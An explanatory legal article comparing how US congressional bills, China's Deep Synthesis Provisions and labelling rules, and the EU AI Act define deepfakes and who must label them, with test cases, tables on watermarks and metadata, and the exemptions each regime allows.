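# How laws define deepfakes: China, the EU AI Act and US bills compared

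## The three legal texts and their legal force

In everyday speech, a deepfake is a realistic image, sound recording or video made or altered with software. The word combines "deep learning", the many-layered form of machine learning behind the technique, and "fake". It comes from the username of a Reddit member who began posting pornographic videos in late 2017, using software to put famous actresses' faces on other performers' bodies.

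Legislators have since tried to define this loose word in a way that courts and regulators can apply, and their definitions differ considerably. In the United States, Congresswoman Yvette Clarke's DEEP FAKES Accountability Act (first introduced in 2019) covers harmful false depictions of a person. China's Deep Synthesis Provisions (in force since January 2023) cover a family of technologies, regardless of what people make with them. The European Union's AI Act, whose deepfake duties have applied since August 2026, covers content that falsely appears real. Only the Chinese and European texts are law, as Clarke's bill never reached a vote.

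### Clarke's bills

Sexual images were the first use of the technique, but it was mainly fear for the 2020 election that brought the subject to Congress. Frost (2019), in *Clarke introduces bill to combat high-tech altered videos*, described the mood that June. A doctored video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had drawn more than 2.5 million hits on Facebook, and activists had uploaded to Instagram a fake Mark Zuckerberg who boasted of controlling billions of people's data. Facebook made both videos less visible but left them up. At a hearing the day after Clarke introduced her bill, Adam Schiff, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, played a clip in which German researchers worked the faces of Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin like puppets. Schiff also worried about the reverse problem, that people would stop believing real videos. (The Pelosi clip, incidentally, was genuine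 footage that someone had slowed down, with no AI involved. It was already unclear what a law against deepfakes ought to cover.)

A bill in Congress is only a proposal. It becomes federal law if the House and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it, or if two thirds of each chamber override a veto. Clarke introduced hers on 12 June 2019 with 28 co-sponsors, all Democrats, according to LegiScan's *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act* (2019). The House sent it to three committees (Judiciary, Energy and Commerce, and Homeland Security), which referred it to subcommittees. The last referral, on 28 June, was the final action on the bill.

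Clarke introduced new versions in 2021 and, with Glenn Ivey of Maryland, in September 2023, but neither became law. The 2023 text was broader, and Yvette Clarke's office (2023) listed among its provisions a programme for sharing information about malicious deepfakes, a duty on social media platforms to detect them, and a requirement that platforms be able to carry "content credentials", a kind of provenance record explained below. The stated purpose also changed. In 2019 Clarke spoke of election interference by foreign and domestic players, but in 2023 her office wrote that the original bill had been meant to help victims of deepfake pornography. Clarke told Saliba (2023), in *Bill would criminalize 'extremely harmful' online 'deepfakes'*, that the aim was a "baseline" for identifying who intends harm.

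Clarke does not appear to have introduced a version in the 2025–26 Congress. Nobody has ever had to comply with the bills, and no court has interpreted them. They are still useful for comparison because they show how American legislators drafted a labelling duty for deepfakes before China or the EU had settled on theirs. The duty applies to an "advanced technological false personation record", or false personation record for short.

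### What Congress did instead

The federal law that did pass, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, contains no general labelling duty. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. It criminalises publishing sexually exploitative images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove such images on notice. The removal duty began a year after the signing, in May 2026. The sponsor's side described both provisions in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz's Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn'* when the text was still a bill. At that stage, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican behind it, had asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate, but Cory Booker blocked it, as any single senator can.

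Two further bills are well advanced but not yet law. The DEFIANCE Act would let people sue anyone who knowingly makes or shares sexually explicit deepfakes of them without their consent. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026. The bill was still at the House desk on 2 December, without a vote, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), which tracks statements about it by members of Congress. Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026).

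The NO FAKES Act is broader and less far along. It would give everyone an intellectual property right in their own voice and visual likeness, and would require platforms to remove unlicensed deepfakes, sexual or not. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June 2026. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Marsha Blackburn's office, called the vote unanimous. That is true only in a narrow sense, because it was a voice vote and Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) named four senators, including Cruz, who had noted concerns, mostly about free speech. When Blackburn tried to pass the bill on the Senate floor on 30 September, Cruz alone blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which cited Politico.

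At least one bill would amend the law that passed. Jake Auchincloss and Celeste Maloy introduced the Deepfake Liability Act in the House on 1 December 2025. According to GovInfo's *Deepfake Liability Act* (2025), its purpose is to amend both the TAKE IT DOWN Act and section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post.

All these bills will lapse if they have not become law by 3 January 2027, when the current two-year Congress, the 119th, ends. The Senate has passed the DEFIANCE Act, but in the next Congress a member would have to reintroduce it under a new number, and both chambers would have to pass it. The practical deadline is earlier because the House leaves Washington in December. The digital rights group Fight for the Future tells supporters in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that this is the last chance before having to "start all over". The TAKE IT DOWN Act is already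 law and will stay in force.

### China's departmental rule

In Chinese legislation, statutes from the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee rank just below the constitution. They are followed by administrative regulations from the State Council (the cabinet), then by departmental rules from individual ministries and agencies. A departmental rule binds people and companies throughout the country and needs no vote in the legislature, but it must rest on higher-ranking law and cannot contradict it. Its rank also limits the fines it can set.

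The Deep Synthesis Provisions are a rule of this kind. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft for comment in January 2022. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), a translation from a Stanford University project, shows that Article 1 based the draft on three statutes, covering cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and on a State Council regulation on internet information services. The Cyberspace Administration issued the final text, which has 25 articles, jointly with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security. China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022) dates the final text to 25 November 2022 and gives 10 January 2023 as the date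 it took effect.

The agency's reasons only partly overlapped with the American ones. In an explanatory note to the draft, which DigiChina reprints in Chinese, it wrote that people were using the technology to spread illegal information, damage others' reputations and impersonate them to commit fraud, and that this could endanger national security and social stability. It also cited a Communist Party plan for 2020–2025 that called for rules on *shendu weizao*, "deep forgery", the usual Chinese term for deepfakes. The Provisions instead use *shendu hecheng*, "deep synthesis", which does not imply deceit. They define it as technologies that use generative algorithms to make or edit text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes.

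The Provisions require more than labelling. Users must prove their real identity. Providers, roughly those who offer a deep synthesis service, must refute rumours spread through it and report them to the authorities. Neither providers nor users may use such services to make or pass on false news. In substance, the Provisions regulate how an industry operates rather than fakes as such.

English translations of the draft are easy to find and could be mistaken for the final law, which differs from it. For example, the draft counted a company that only supplied technical support as a provider, whereas China Justice Observer's summary of the final version lists "technical supporters" separately.

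In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration and three other bodies added a second instrument, the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025. The Labelling Measures leave the 2022 Provisions in force and specify how services must label what they generate. The 2022 text alone therefore omits much of the current Chinese regime.

### The EU regulation

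The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the AI Act, officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, on 13 June 2024. As a regulation, it is "directly applicable", which means it binds companies and individuals in all 27 member states without being written into national law, unlike an EU directive, which sets a goal that each national parliament must write into its own law. National authorities mostly enforce the AI Act, but national governments cannot change the duties it imposes.

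The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties began later. The transparency duties in Article 50, which cover deepfakes, have applied since 2 August 2026. Article 50 relies on the definition in Article 3(60), which spells "deep fake" as two words. It divides these duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. Roughly, providers must build marks into what their systems generate, and deployers must tell people that they are looking at a deepfake.

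Providers of generators that were on the market before 2 August had an extension until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026). That extension has ended, so the same duty now applies to old and new generators.

Texts with less legal force supplement the Act. On 20 July 2026 the Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on how it reads Article 50, but it had approved only their content. In *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), it postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready and stated that the guidelines would become applicable only then. Formal adoption seems to have followed. On the official page for the final text, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), the Commission says it has adopted the guidelines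 and offers them in 23 languages. The page is dated 20 July and was last updated on 5 November, so formal adoption probably came in the autumn, although the page gives no separate date for it.

Adoption does not make the guidelines binding, but national market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, will probably follow them, and the guidelines are meant to shape that enforcement, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm note. The EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what Article 50 means. Companies can also sign a voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have confirmed as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

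### Labels, watermarks and metadata

The texts rely on two basic ways of flagging synthetic content. A perceptible label is a notice that people can see or hear without any tool, such as a caption or a spoken announcement. A machine-readable mark is a signal in the file that software can detect. Chinese rules call the first an explicit label and the second an implicit label.

Machine-readable marks come in two main forms, metadata and watermarks. Metadata is information stored in the file alongside the content, like the date and camera model that a phone attaches to a photograph. It can record in detail which system made the file, when, and what edits followed. Content credentials are metadata with a cryptographic signature, which lets software check whether anyone has tampered with the record. A watermark, as the term is used here, is a pattern of tiny changes that the generator makes to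 the pixels or sound, too slight for a person to notice but detectable by matching software. (A visible logo across a picture is also called a watermark, but here it would count as a perceptible label.) A watermark usually carries much less information than metadata, sometimes little more than which generator made the content, but it is harder to lose.

Suppose a town council uses a video generator to make a clip in which a lifelike, invented presenter announces that a bridge will close. The words "AI-generated" stay in the bottom corner throughout. The file's metadata names the generator and the time of creation, and every frame has a watermark. A resident films the clip off a laptop screen with a phone and posts the recording. Someone else downloads the original and crops out the label.

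| In the council's file | Who can notice it | In the phone recording | In the cropped copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption in the corner | Any viewer | Still there, if the corner is in shot | Gone |
| Metadata | Software that reads the file's data | Gone, because the phone has made a new file | Depends on the editing program |
| Watermark | Software that knows the pattern | May survive, if the picture is good enough | Usually survives a small crop |

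Captions, metadata and watermarks can each be lost or removed, which is presumably why the EU's Code of Practice calls for several layers of marking. A clip with none of them proves very little, because it may be genuine, its generator may never have added them, or somebody may have stripped them out.

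## What each law counts as a deepfake

A law can require a label on a clip only if its definition covers the clip. The three definitions treat the council's video of an invented presenter differently. Clarke's bills would not have applied to it, because the presenter is not a real person. The Chinese Provisions cover the technology used to make it. The EU AI Act probably covers the video too, depending on how one reads the word "existing".

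### Clarke's false personation record

Clarke's bills use a wide term, "deep fake", and a narrower one within it, "false personation record", which triggers the labelling duty. The wide term matters mainly for software makers, who would have had duties of their own. The wording discussed here comes from the 2021 text of the DEEP FAKES Accountability Act. The original bill had the same main elements, judging by a June 2019 description from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

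A "deep fake" in the 2021 text is a video, film, sound recording, image or photograph, or something substantially derived from one, that appears to show real speech or conduct by a person who never said or did it. Making it must also have depended substantially on "technical means, rather than the ability of another person" to impersonate that person, so even a convincing impression by a comedian in a wig does not count. The definition does not mention AI, so a photograph altered by hand in ordinary editing software can qualify. Under another clause, the word "advanced" in "advanced technological false personation record" does not narrow the term.

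A "deep fake" counts as a false personation record only if it shows "material activity" and the person in it did not consent. A reasonable person would also have to believe it, given its quality and the kind of channel it appears on.

"Material activity" means falsified speech, conduct or depiction that harms a person or society, or that a reasonable person would recognise as tending to. The bill's list of harms includes financial loss, incitement to violence and changing the course of an election, but also embarrassment and "misrepresentation". A believable fake that could not hurt anyone would need no label, but this condition might not have excluded much, because a believable video of someone saying what they never said arguably misrepresents them whatever the words are. No court ever had to decide how much the harm test excludes.

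EFF called the definition overbroad and thought Congress was confused about what a deepfake is. At the June 2019 hearing, members brought up doctored photos, news articles, the scenes in *Forrest Gump* that splice Tom Hanks into historical footage, and the lip-syncing of the pop duo Milli Vanilli.

A fake of a dead person meets the definition only if showing it is also substantially likely to help someone commit a crime, or to interfere improperly with an election, a debate on public policy or official proceedings. The heirs can give consent. A new song in a dead singer's cloned voice would normally fall outside the definition even if the heirs objected. A video of a dead president endorsing a current candidate might well fall inside it.

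The *DEEPFAKES Accountability Act* (2023) barely changed the definitions. Clarke dropped "falsified" from "material activity" and wrote "deepfake" as one word. Neither edit seems to matter, since the record must still show something the person did not do.

### China's six classes of technology

The Chinese definition is about tools. After its general wording about generative algorithms, Article 23 of the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), in an unofficial English translation, lists six classes of technology:

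- text, such as style conversion and question-and-answer dialogue
- voice, such as text-to-speech and voice conversion
- other audio, such as music generation
- faces, gestures and other biometric features in images and video, including face swapping
- everything else in images and video, including the enhancement and restoration of pictures
- digital characters and virtual scenes, such as 3D reconstructions

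The list is open-ended ("including but not limited to"), and the definition applies whether or not the content is false, harmful or made without consent. Software that uses a generative model to restore a faded photograph is deep synthesis technology, and so is a synthetic voice that reads out train times. The Provisions apply to both if a company offers them as an internet information service. Article 23 defines users just as broadly, as anyone who uses such a service to make, copy, publish or transmit information.

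The Provisions address consent, falsity and deception in their rules of conduct, outside the definition of deep synthesis. Article 14 deals with consent to the editing of faces and voices, and Article 6 bans fake news. Under Article 17, whether a provider must add a conspicuous label depends partly on whether the service "might cause confusion or mislead the public". The definition has no such condition, so a chatbot that nobody could mistake for a human still counts as deep synthesis.

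Under this approach, regulators can tell whether their rules apply without judging whether a clip is true. But the rules also cover many harmless products, and they miss a damaging fake if its maker used no generative algorithm.

### The EU's deep fake

Article 3(60) of the EU AI Act defines a deepfake as a picture, sound recording or video that someone has made or altered with AI. It must resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and it must also be something that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". This definition excludes text and anything made without AI, and it doesn't require harm or lack of consent.

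The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) divide this wording into four criteria, all of which must be met. The content must resemble a subject, the subject must be "existing", it must be one of the listed kinds, and the content must falsely appear to be authentic or truthful.

The preamble to the EU AI Act sets a slightly stricter test of resemblance than the article does. *Recital 134*, on the European Commission's website, uses the phrase "appreciably resembles", which the Commission takes to mean a high level of similarity, judged largely by distinctive features, though the match need not be exact. Deployers have to make the comparison themselves, case by case.

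A deep fake can depict much more than faces. "Persons" includes voices and ways of behaving, and "objects" includes buildings, artworks and consumer goods. An AI image on a package can therefore be a deep fake if it makes the product look better than it is. "Entities" means animals and other living things.

#### "Existing"

The Commission's reading of "existing" is the most contestable part of the guidelines. The Commission considers this requirement met if the content resembles something that exists, "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed". An invented face or street therefore counts if it looks realistic. Dragons, elephants driving cars and people flying unaided do not count, as long as they have no potential to mislead.

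This reading is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "existing", which doesn't cover a person who merely could exist. Legislators could have written "realistic" if they meant that. The reading also makes "existing" nearly redundant, because the requirement of a false appearance would already exclude most depictions of dragons.

There is also a textual argument for the other side. The list includes "events", and a faked event is usually one that never took place. If "existing events" meant only particular events that really happened, a fabricated riot would fall outside the definition unless it also showed a real person, place or object, which would be a strange gap in a rule about deception. It makes more sense to read "existing events" as the sort of events that happen, and it is then natural to read "existing persons" the same way.

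The European Commission relies instead on the purpose of the labelling duty, which is to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation and fraud. Plausible inventions can be a major source of deception, so on this argument the duty would fail if it did not cover them. Some legal scholars make the same argument and warn that a narrow reading would exempt some synthetic media from the transparency duties.

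The EU's Court of Justice generally considers a law's wording, context and purpose together, so it may well accept the Commission's view. But only the Court can settle the point, and until it does, a company that doesn't label an invented spokesperson has a reasonable defence.

#### "Would falsely appear to a person"

The statute uses the phrase "authentic *or* truthful", and the two words mean different things. Authenticity concerns how the content came about, such as whether a real person took part, while truthfulness concerns whether what it conveys is correct. A synthetic newsreader who reads out accurate news can therefore be a deep fake, because the newsreader is not real.

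The EU AI Act's test is objective, so content can be a deep fake even if the deployer never meant to deceive anyone. Much depends on the message, the setting and what the audience expects. Cinema audiences do not expect every background to be real, so AI-generated scenery is unlikely to make a film a deep fake, but the Commission thinks a de-aged actor or a digital replica of a dead one is likely to. Photorealistic content is more likely to count as a deep fake, but photorealism alone is not decisive.

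The Commission also says that if a deployer can foresee that the audience will include children, elderly people or others with little digital experience, a false appearance to them may be enough, even if the average person would not be deceived. This reading fits the statute much better than the reading of "existing" does, since the article refers simply to "a person". It is easier to meet than Clarke's "reasonable person" test. A clip that fools many eight-year-olds and few adults could be a deep fake in the EU if children were a foreseeable audience, but would probably not have been a false personation record. However, the Commission does not expect deployers to account for third parties who spread the content beyond its foreseeable audience, so a company that puts a clip in its staff newsletter does not have to assume that the whole public will see it.

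#### Where photo editing ends

Many phones now process every photograph with AI, which makes it hard to say which photographs count as "manipulated". In *What constitutes a Deep Fake?*, Meding and Sorge (2024) examined the line between legitimate processing and manipulation, and warned that the EU AI Act's unclear provisions could produce exceptions that are too broad or too limited. One of their examples is moon photographs taken with Samsung phones, which use AI to bring out detail that the small lens can hardly capture.

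The European Commission has since given a partial answer, based more on an edit's effect than on the technique. Removing a passer-by, correcting colours or reducing noise will often be too minor to affect whether people think a picture is authentic. Similar edits can matter more in other contexts, and the Commission singles out substantial AI editing of backgrounds in news photographs.

By that standard, an enhanced moon on a postcard is probably not a deep fake. The same picture in an advertisement for the phone's camera might be, since buyers could take it as evidence of what the lens can do. The standard is sensible, but it sets no clear line, and whoever edits the picture has to predict how other people will see it.

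### Digital forgeries and digital replicas

Congress has used narrower terms. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate visual depiction of an identifiable person, made or altered with AI or any other technology, that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. Audio alone does not count. A person can be identifiable even if their face is not visible, for example by a unique birthmark.

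Congress put consent and harm in the offence rather than in this definition. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must show, among other things, that the victim did not consent to publication and that publication caused harm or the publisher intended it to. If the victim is a minor, the offence depends on whether the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse sexual desire. An image can therefore be a digital forgery even if no one has committed a crime. Under Clarke's bills, by contrast, a fake made with consent would not have been a false personation record.

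The version of the DEFIANCE Act that the Senate passed has a very similar term, "intimate digital forgery", but adds that the image remains a forgery whatever label or context accompanies it. Without that clause, a defendant could argue that a caption reading "fake" makes the image easy to tell from a real one.

The *NO FAKES Act of 2026* defines a "digital replica" as a new, computer-generated, "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as the voice or visual likeness of an individual, living or dead. Either the individual never gave the performance, or someone has materially altered its "fundamental character". Remixing and remastering authorised by the copyright holder do not count. Because the definition is about identity more than deception, an album openly sold as an AI tribute to a dead singer would contain digital replicas even if it fooled nobody. Whether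 the right holder authorised them affects liability, but not whether they meet the definition.

Digital forgeries and digital replicas both require an actual individual. A faked flood or an invented doctor is neither.

### Seven test cases

The table applies the three main definitions to seven cases. All the content except the slowed-down footage was made with generative AI. A "yes" in the Chinese column means the technology counts as deep synthesis. A "yes" in any column does not determine whether the content needs a label.

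| Case | False personation record (Clarke) | Deep synthesis (China) | Deep fake (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A politician gives a speech that never happened | Yes, if the politician did not consent | Yes | Yes |
| A chief executive's avatar, made with consent, congratulates the staff | No, because of the consent | Yes | Yes, in the Commission's view |
| A realistic explosion with no people | No, because it shows no person | Yes | Yes if the place is real, otherwise probably |
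| An invented but realistic person recommends a product | No, because the person is not real | Yes | Probably |
| An AI-written news article | No, because it is text | Yes | No, because it is text |
| Genuine footage of a politician, slowed down in ordinary editing software | Probably | Probably not | No, because it involves no AI |
| A sphinx flies over the Eiffel Tower | No, because it shows no person | Yes | No |

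The politician's speech is the only case that all three definitions clearly cover. Clarke's definition requires harm, but a believable fake speech would almost always pose some risk to a reputation or a public debate.

The European Commission's list of deep fakes includes a realistic synthetic avatar of a chief executive who congratulates employees on their work and the year's results. The video counts even if the results are accurate and the executive approved every word, because it is not an authentic recording. It might not count if the staff knew to expect an avatar. Clarke's bills would not have required a label if the executive had consented to the avatar, even if it announced false profits to investors, although the law on fraud would still apply.

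If an image of an explosion shows a recognisable railway station, it resembles an existing place, so the EU definition covers it even on a narrow reading. If it shows a warehouse that never existed, whether the definition covers it depends on whether the Commission's interpretation of "existing" is correct.

The EU AI Act probably covers deepfakes of invented people. The Commission counts realistic AI-generated avatars as "persons", and it treats a "realistic synthetic influencer" who tests a sponsored product as a deep fake that does not qualify for the lighter rules on art and satire. The point is not certain, because this is where the Commission's reading is furthest from the Act's wording. Clarke's definition excludes invented people, because the record must show a living or deceased person.

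A news article full of invented quotations would fall outside Clarke's definition, which covers recordings and images. The EU AI Act does not count AI-written text as a deep fake either, but it has a separate duty for some such text on matters of public interest.

**The slowed-down footage** is the 2019 Pelosi video. Lipkowitz (2020), in *Manipulated Reality, Menaced Democracy*, a law student's assessment of Clarke's original bill, contrasted the video with deepfake technology and seemed to assume that the bill would not cover the video. The definition's wording suggests that it would, because Pelosi never spoke with that slur, editing software is a technical means, and the listed harms include reputational damage. But she did speak the words, so a court might have found that the clip showed her real speech, badly distorted.

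China's rules do not cover a clip that has only been slowed down, because slowing it needs no generative algorithm. The EU's AI Act does not apply either. However, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has almost the same definition but does not require the use of AI. That definition appears in a list of measures that very large platforms and search engines may take against risks, which includes marking such content prominently. EU legislators therefore already had a technology-neutral definition when they wrote the AI Act, but they limited the new duty to AI.

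The European Commission lists a picture of a sphinx with the Eiffel Tower among its examples of things that are not deep fakes. The tower exists, so the picture resembles an existing object, but it doesn't count because hardly anyone would think the scene was real. If the picture showed a burning helicopter instead of the sphinx, it would be a deep fake.

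## What must be labelled, by whom, and what is exempt

A clip that meets one of these definitions may still need no label, and the texts make different people responsible for labelling. Clarke's bills put the duty on whoever makes the fake. China puts it mostly on the companies whose services generate and distribute content. In the EU, the company that offers the generator must mark the file, and anyone who uses the generator professionally must disclose the fake to the audience.

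### Clarke's bills: the maker labels

Clarke's 2021 bill would have required any company or individual that produced a false personation record to label it, if they intended to distribute it online or knew that someone would. People who only reposted a clip would not have had to label it, but they would have been barred from removing the maker's labels.

The notices depend on the medium:

- A video with sound needs at least one spoken statement that it contains altered sound and pictures, and a written statement at the bottom of the picture from beginning to end.
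- A silent video or a still image needs only the written statement.
- A sound recording needs a spoken statement at the start and, if it lasts more than two minutes, at least one more in every two-minute period after that.

Each statement must also briefly describe the extent of the alteration, so the disclaimer would take up a good part of a ten-second clip. Anything with moving pictures also needs an embedded watermark, but still images and sound recordings do not. This omission is odd because a caption is easy to crop off a photograph.

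Software makers had a lighter duty. If they reasonably believed that people would use their product to make deepfakes, they had to build in the ability to add the watermark and notices, but the software did not have to add them automatically. They also had to require users to acknowledge that they knew their legal obligations.

Clarke's 2023 bill replaces the watermark with "content provenance technologies" or something similar, and video with sound also needs a link or icon. Online platforms would have to detect deepfakes and be able to add provenance data and notices to them, but the bill doesn't require platforms to label the deepfakes they detect. Clarke may have assumed they would, but platforms' lawyers probably wouldn't read the bill as requiring it.

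### China: the service labels, and the platform checks

Under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, a provider's duties begin before users create any content. Article 9 requires providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile phone or identity card number, and bars them from letting unverified users publish. If a service can edit faces or voices, Article 14 requires the provider to prompt users to notify the person whose face or voice is being edited and obtain that person's separate consent. It does not require the provider to check that users have obtained this consent.

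The Provisions set two levels of labelling. Under Article 16, providers must mark everything that users produce or edit with the service, without interfering with its use. Article 17 adds a conspicuous label for services that might confuse or mislead the public. It lists human-like text, synthetic or imitated voices, generated or altered faces, and realistic immersive scenes, plus a catch-all for anything else that generates or significantly alters content. Other providers need only offer a labelling function and tell users about it. This last group is probably small because the catch-all is so wide, and perhaps consists mainly of services for light retouching. Article 18 forbids anyone to use technical measures to delete, alter or conceal either kind of label.

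#### What the 2025 rules add

The 2022 text did not specify what these labels should look like. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Labelling Measures, settle much of this. A video needs an explicit label at the start and around the picture, and may have others in the middle or at the end. For sound recordings, the label can be a spoken notice or rhythmic signal at the start, middle or end, or a notice on the screen. If users can download the content, the file must contain the explicit label. The implicit label goes in the metadata and records that the content is synthetic, the provider's name or code, and a content number. The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

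A mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on the same day. It specifies details such as the size of explicit labels and how to write the metadata into different file formats, according to ocpl's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*. An explicit label can be, for example, the letters "AI" as ordinary text or superscript (Loeb & Loeb, *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1*, 2025). Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* says mandatory standards have almost the same authority as laws and regulations.

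The largest change concerns platforms that distribute content. They must check the metadata of what users upload and put a notice beside it:

| What the platform finds | What the notice tells viewers |
|---|---|
| Metadata that marks the file as synthetic | The content is synthetic (confirmed) |
| No such metadata, but the user declares the content synthetic | It may be synthetic (possible) |
| Neither, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of AI | It is suspected of being synthetic (suspected) |

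In all three cases the platform also adds its own name or code and a content number to the metadata. The second row is a little strange, because users who admit that their clip is synthetic presumably know, yet their admission leads to a weaker notice than a line of metadata does.

How thoroughly a platform must look for AI-generated content is less clear. The Measures require it to check metadata and to act on any traces of AI it detects, but no article requires it to run a detector on every upload. This fits a senior Cyberspace Administration official's account better than ocpl's description of detection as a duty. The official explained that detection is not mandatory, to keep costs manageable, according to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*.

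Users, including private individuals, must also declare any synthetic content they publish online and use the platform's labelling function. They can ask the service that generates the content for a copy without the explicit label, though the implicit label stays in the file. An advertising agency might do this to avoid having a notice in every draft. The service may agree if its user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling, and it must keep logs of such requests for at least six months.

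### The EU: providers mark, deployers tell the audience

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic sound, images, video and text. The duty applies even when the content could not deceive anyone, as with a cartoon dragon. Providers must also make available a way to detect the marks. The European Commission excludes some output that people do not normally read as content, such as source code and messages between machines. The duty still applies to systems released under an open-source licence.

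Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to disclose that a deep fake is AI-generated or manipulated, clearly and no later than when a person first sees or hears it. The label must be perceptible, so deployers cannot rely on the provider's watermark. If viewers are likely to join partway through, as with a live stream, a notice at the start is not enough. A company that commissions an advertisement but lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI is not the deployer.

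#### Text on matters of public interest

Deployers must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission interprets this rule broadly. For example, it includes a newspaper's AI summary of an article about a town council decision and a listed company's reports to investors, but excludes fantasy novels and a news summary that a chatbot shows to a single user.

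The text needs no label if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it and either a human has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. Review must include at least a check of the facts, so a spelling check is not enough. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies. The exception therefore covers newspapers that edit AI drafts properly, but not a website that publishes AI-generated articles on EU policy without human oversight.

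#### Platforms and private individuals

Under the EU AI Act, platforms that only host other people's content are neither providers nor deployers, because they have no authority over how the AI system was used. A platform that offers its own image generator, however, is a provider of that generator. The Commission encourages hosting platforms to preserve marks and labels, but the Act does not require it. A platform that hosts a video may therefore have to add a notice to it in China but have no duty under the Act to label it in the EU.

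The Commission takes the view that deployers' duties do not apply to individuals who make deep fakes in a personal, non-professional capacity and spread them on social media. People who regularly earn money from such activity count as professionals. So a paid influencer must label a deep fake of a celebrity, but a private supporter who posts a fake speech by an election candidate need not, even if millions of people see it. The provider of the generator must still mark the file.

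This is probably the largest gap in the European rules, and the Commission's reading could be challenged. The Commission accepts that the activity must be both personal and non-professional, and it is hard to see how publishing to the whole internet is purely personal. EU data protection law has a similar exemption, and in *Lindqvist* (2003) the Court of Justice refused to apply it to a Swedish church volunteer who had put information about colleagues on a public web page. The Court might take the same approach here. Clarke's bills and the Chinese rules have no such exemption.

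#### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify the form of the marks and labels. Companies can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary, but signatories must carry out the measures the Code treats as mandatory.

Providers who sign must generally mark content with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs neither. Signatories must offer a free detection tool and must not sell tools for removing the marks. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users of the detection tool if it is expensive to run.

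The Chinese rules require metadata that identifies the provider but make the watermark optional. Under the Code, most content must carry a watermark, and naming the provider in the metadata is only encouraged. The Chinese approach therefore makes it easier to trace who generated a file, as long as the metadata survives, while the European approach is more likely to show that a file is synthetic even if it has been stripped of metadata or re-encoded.

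Deployers who sign must use a label built around the capital letters "AI". They can design their own or use the free EU icons, which come in "generated", "modified" and basic versions. In user tests, people found the versions with explicit wording clearer. A deep fake video needs the label at the start, at regular intervals where possible, and at least after interruptions such as advertising breaks. An audio deep fake normally opens with a short spoken disclaimer, with later reminders if it is long.

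### Exemptions

Clarke's bills waive the spoken and written notices for parody, historical re-enactments and fictional programmes if the context would keep a reasonable person from mistaking the fake conduct for real. This exemption adds little, because a clip that no reasonable person would believe is already outside the definition of a false personation record, so it needs no watermark either.

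The more significant exemption covers edits and derivative works based on films and music from before the law, provided that the performers consented to their original appearance. A studio could apparently alter a 1995 performance so that the actor delivers new lines, and release it without a visible notice even if the actor objected to the new version. The studio would still have to include the watermark.

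In the EU, deployers must still disclose deep fakes in satire and art, but they can use a lighter form of disclosure that must not spoil the work. This applies only if the work is *evidently* artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar. If it is also informative, the normal rule applies. Signatories of the Code can put the lighter label beside the video on a website, or on the ticket or leaflet for a cinema screening. The Code also mentions end credits, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that people must be told by the time they first see the deep fake.

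The Chinese texts contain no exemption for satire, film or art. Filmmakers can ask for copies without the explicit label, but they must declare the synthetic content when they publish it online.

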